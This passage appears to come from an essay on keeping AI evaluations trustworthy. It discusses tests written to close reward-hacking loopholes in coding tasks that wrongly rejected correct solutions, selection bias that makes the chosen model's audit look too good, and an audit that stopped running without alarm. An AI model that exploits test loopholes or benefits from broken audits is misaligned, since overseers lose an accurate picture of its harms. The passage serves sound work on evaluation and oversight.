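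A simpler problem with adding new tests to training is that the tests themselves can be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had AI models write tests to close loopholes in coding tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on a known correct solution, 65 rejected it. Training on such tests would penalize correct solutions. Running each test on a correct solution first catches this problem, but only for tasks that already have one.

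Developers should keep some tests out of both training and selection, because using a test to choose between models can make its results misleading even if no model learns from it. Suppose a developer audits 300 outputs from each of 20 versions of a model, and every version has a true hidden-harm rate of 2%. By chance, the audit of the best-scoring version will typically find only about two harms, or 0.7%. If the developer releases that version and reports its audit result, the reported rate will be about a third of the true rate. A fresh audit of the chosen version would correct the error.

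People running a held-out test also need to know that it still works. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator recreated old failures to see whether the tests caught them. One audit had stopped running without raising an alarm, and a separate report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned results, so missing checks didn't lower the score.

Every held-out test eventually stops being useful if people act on its results. If a developer fixes the leaks an audit found and then repeats the audit on the same tasks, the second audit measures whether the fixes worked, not how much harm remains. Litvak published the planted errors knowing this would make them useless as a test, and recommends repeating the exercise with ten new papers. Developers can likewise move old audit cases into training and draw new ones for the next audit.
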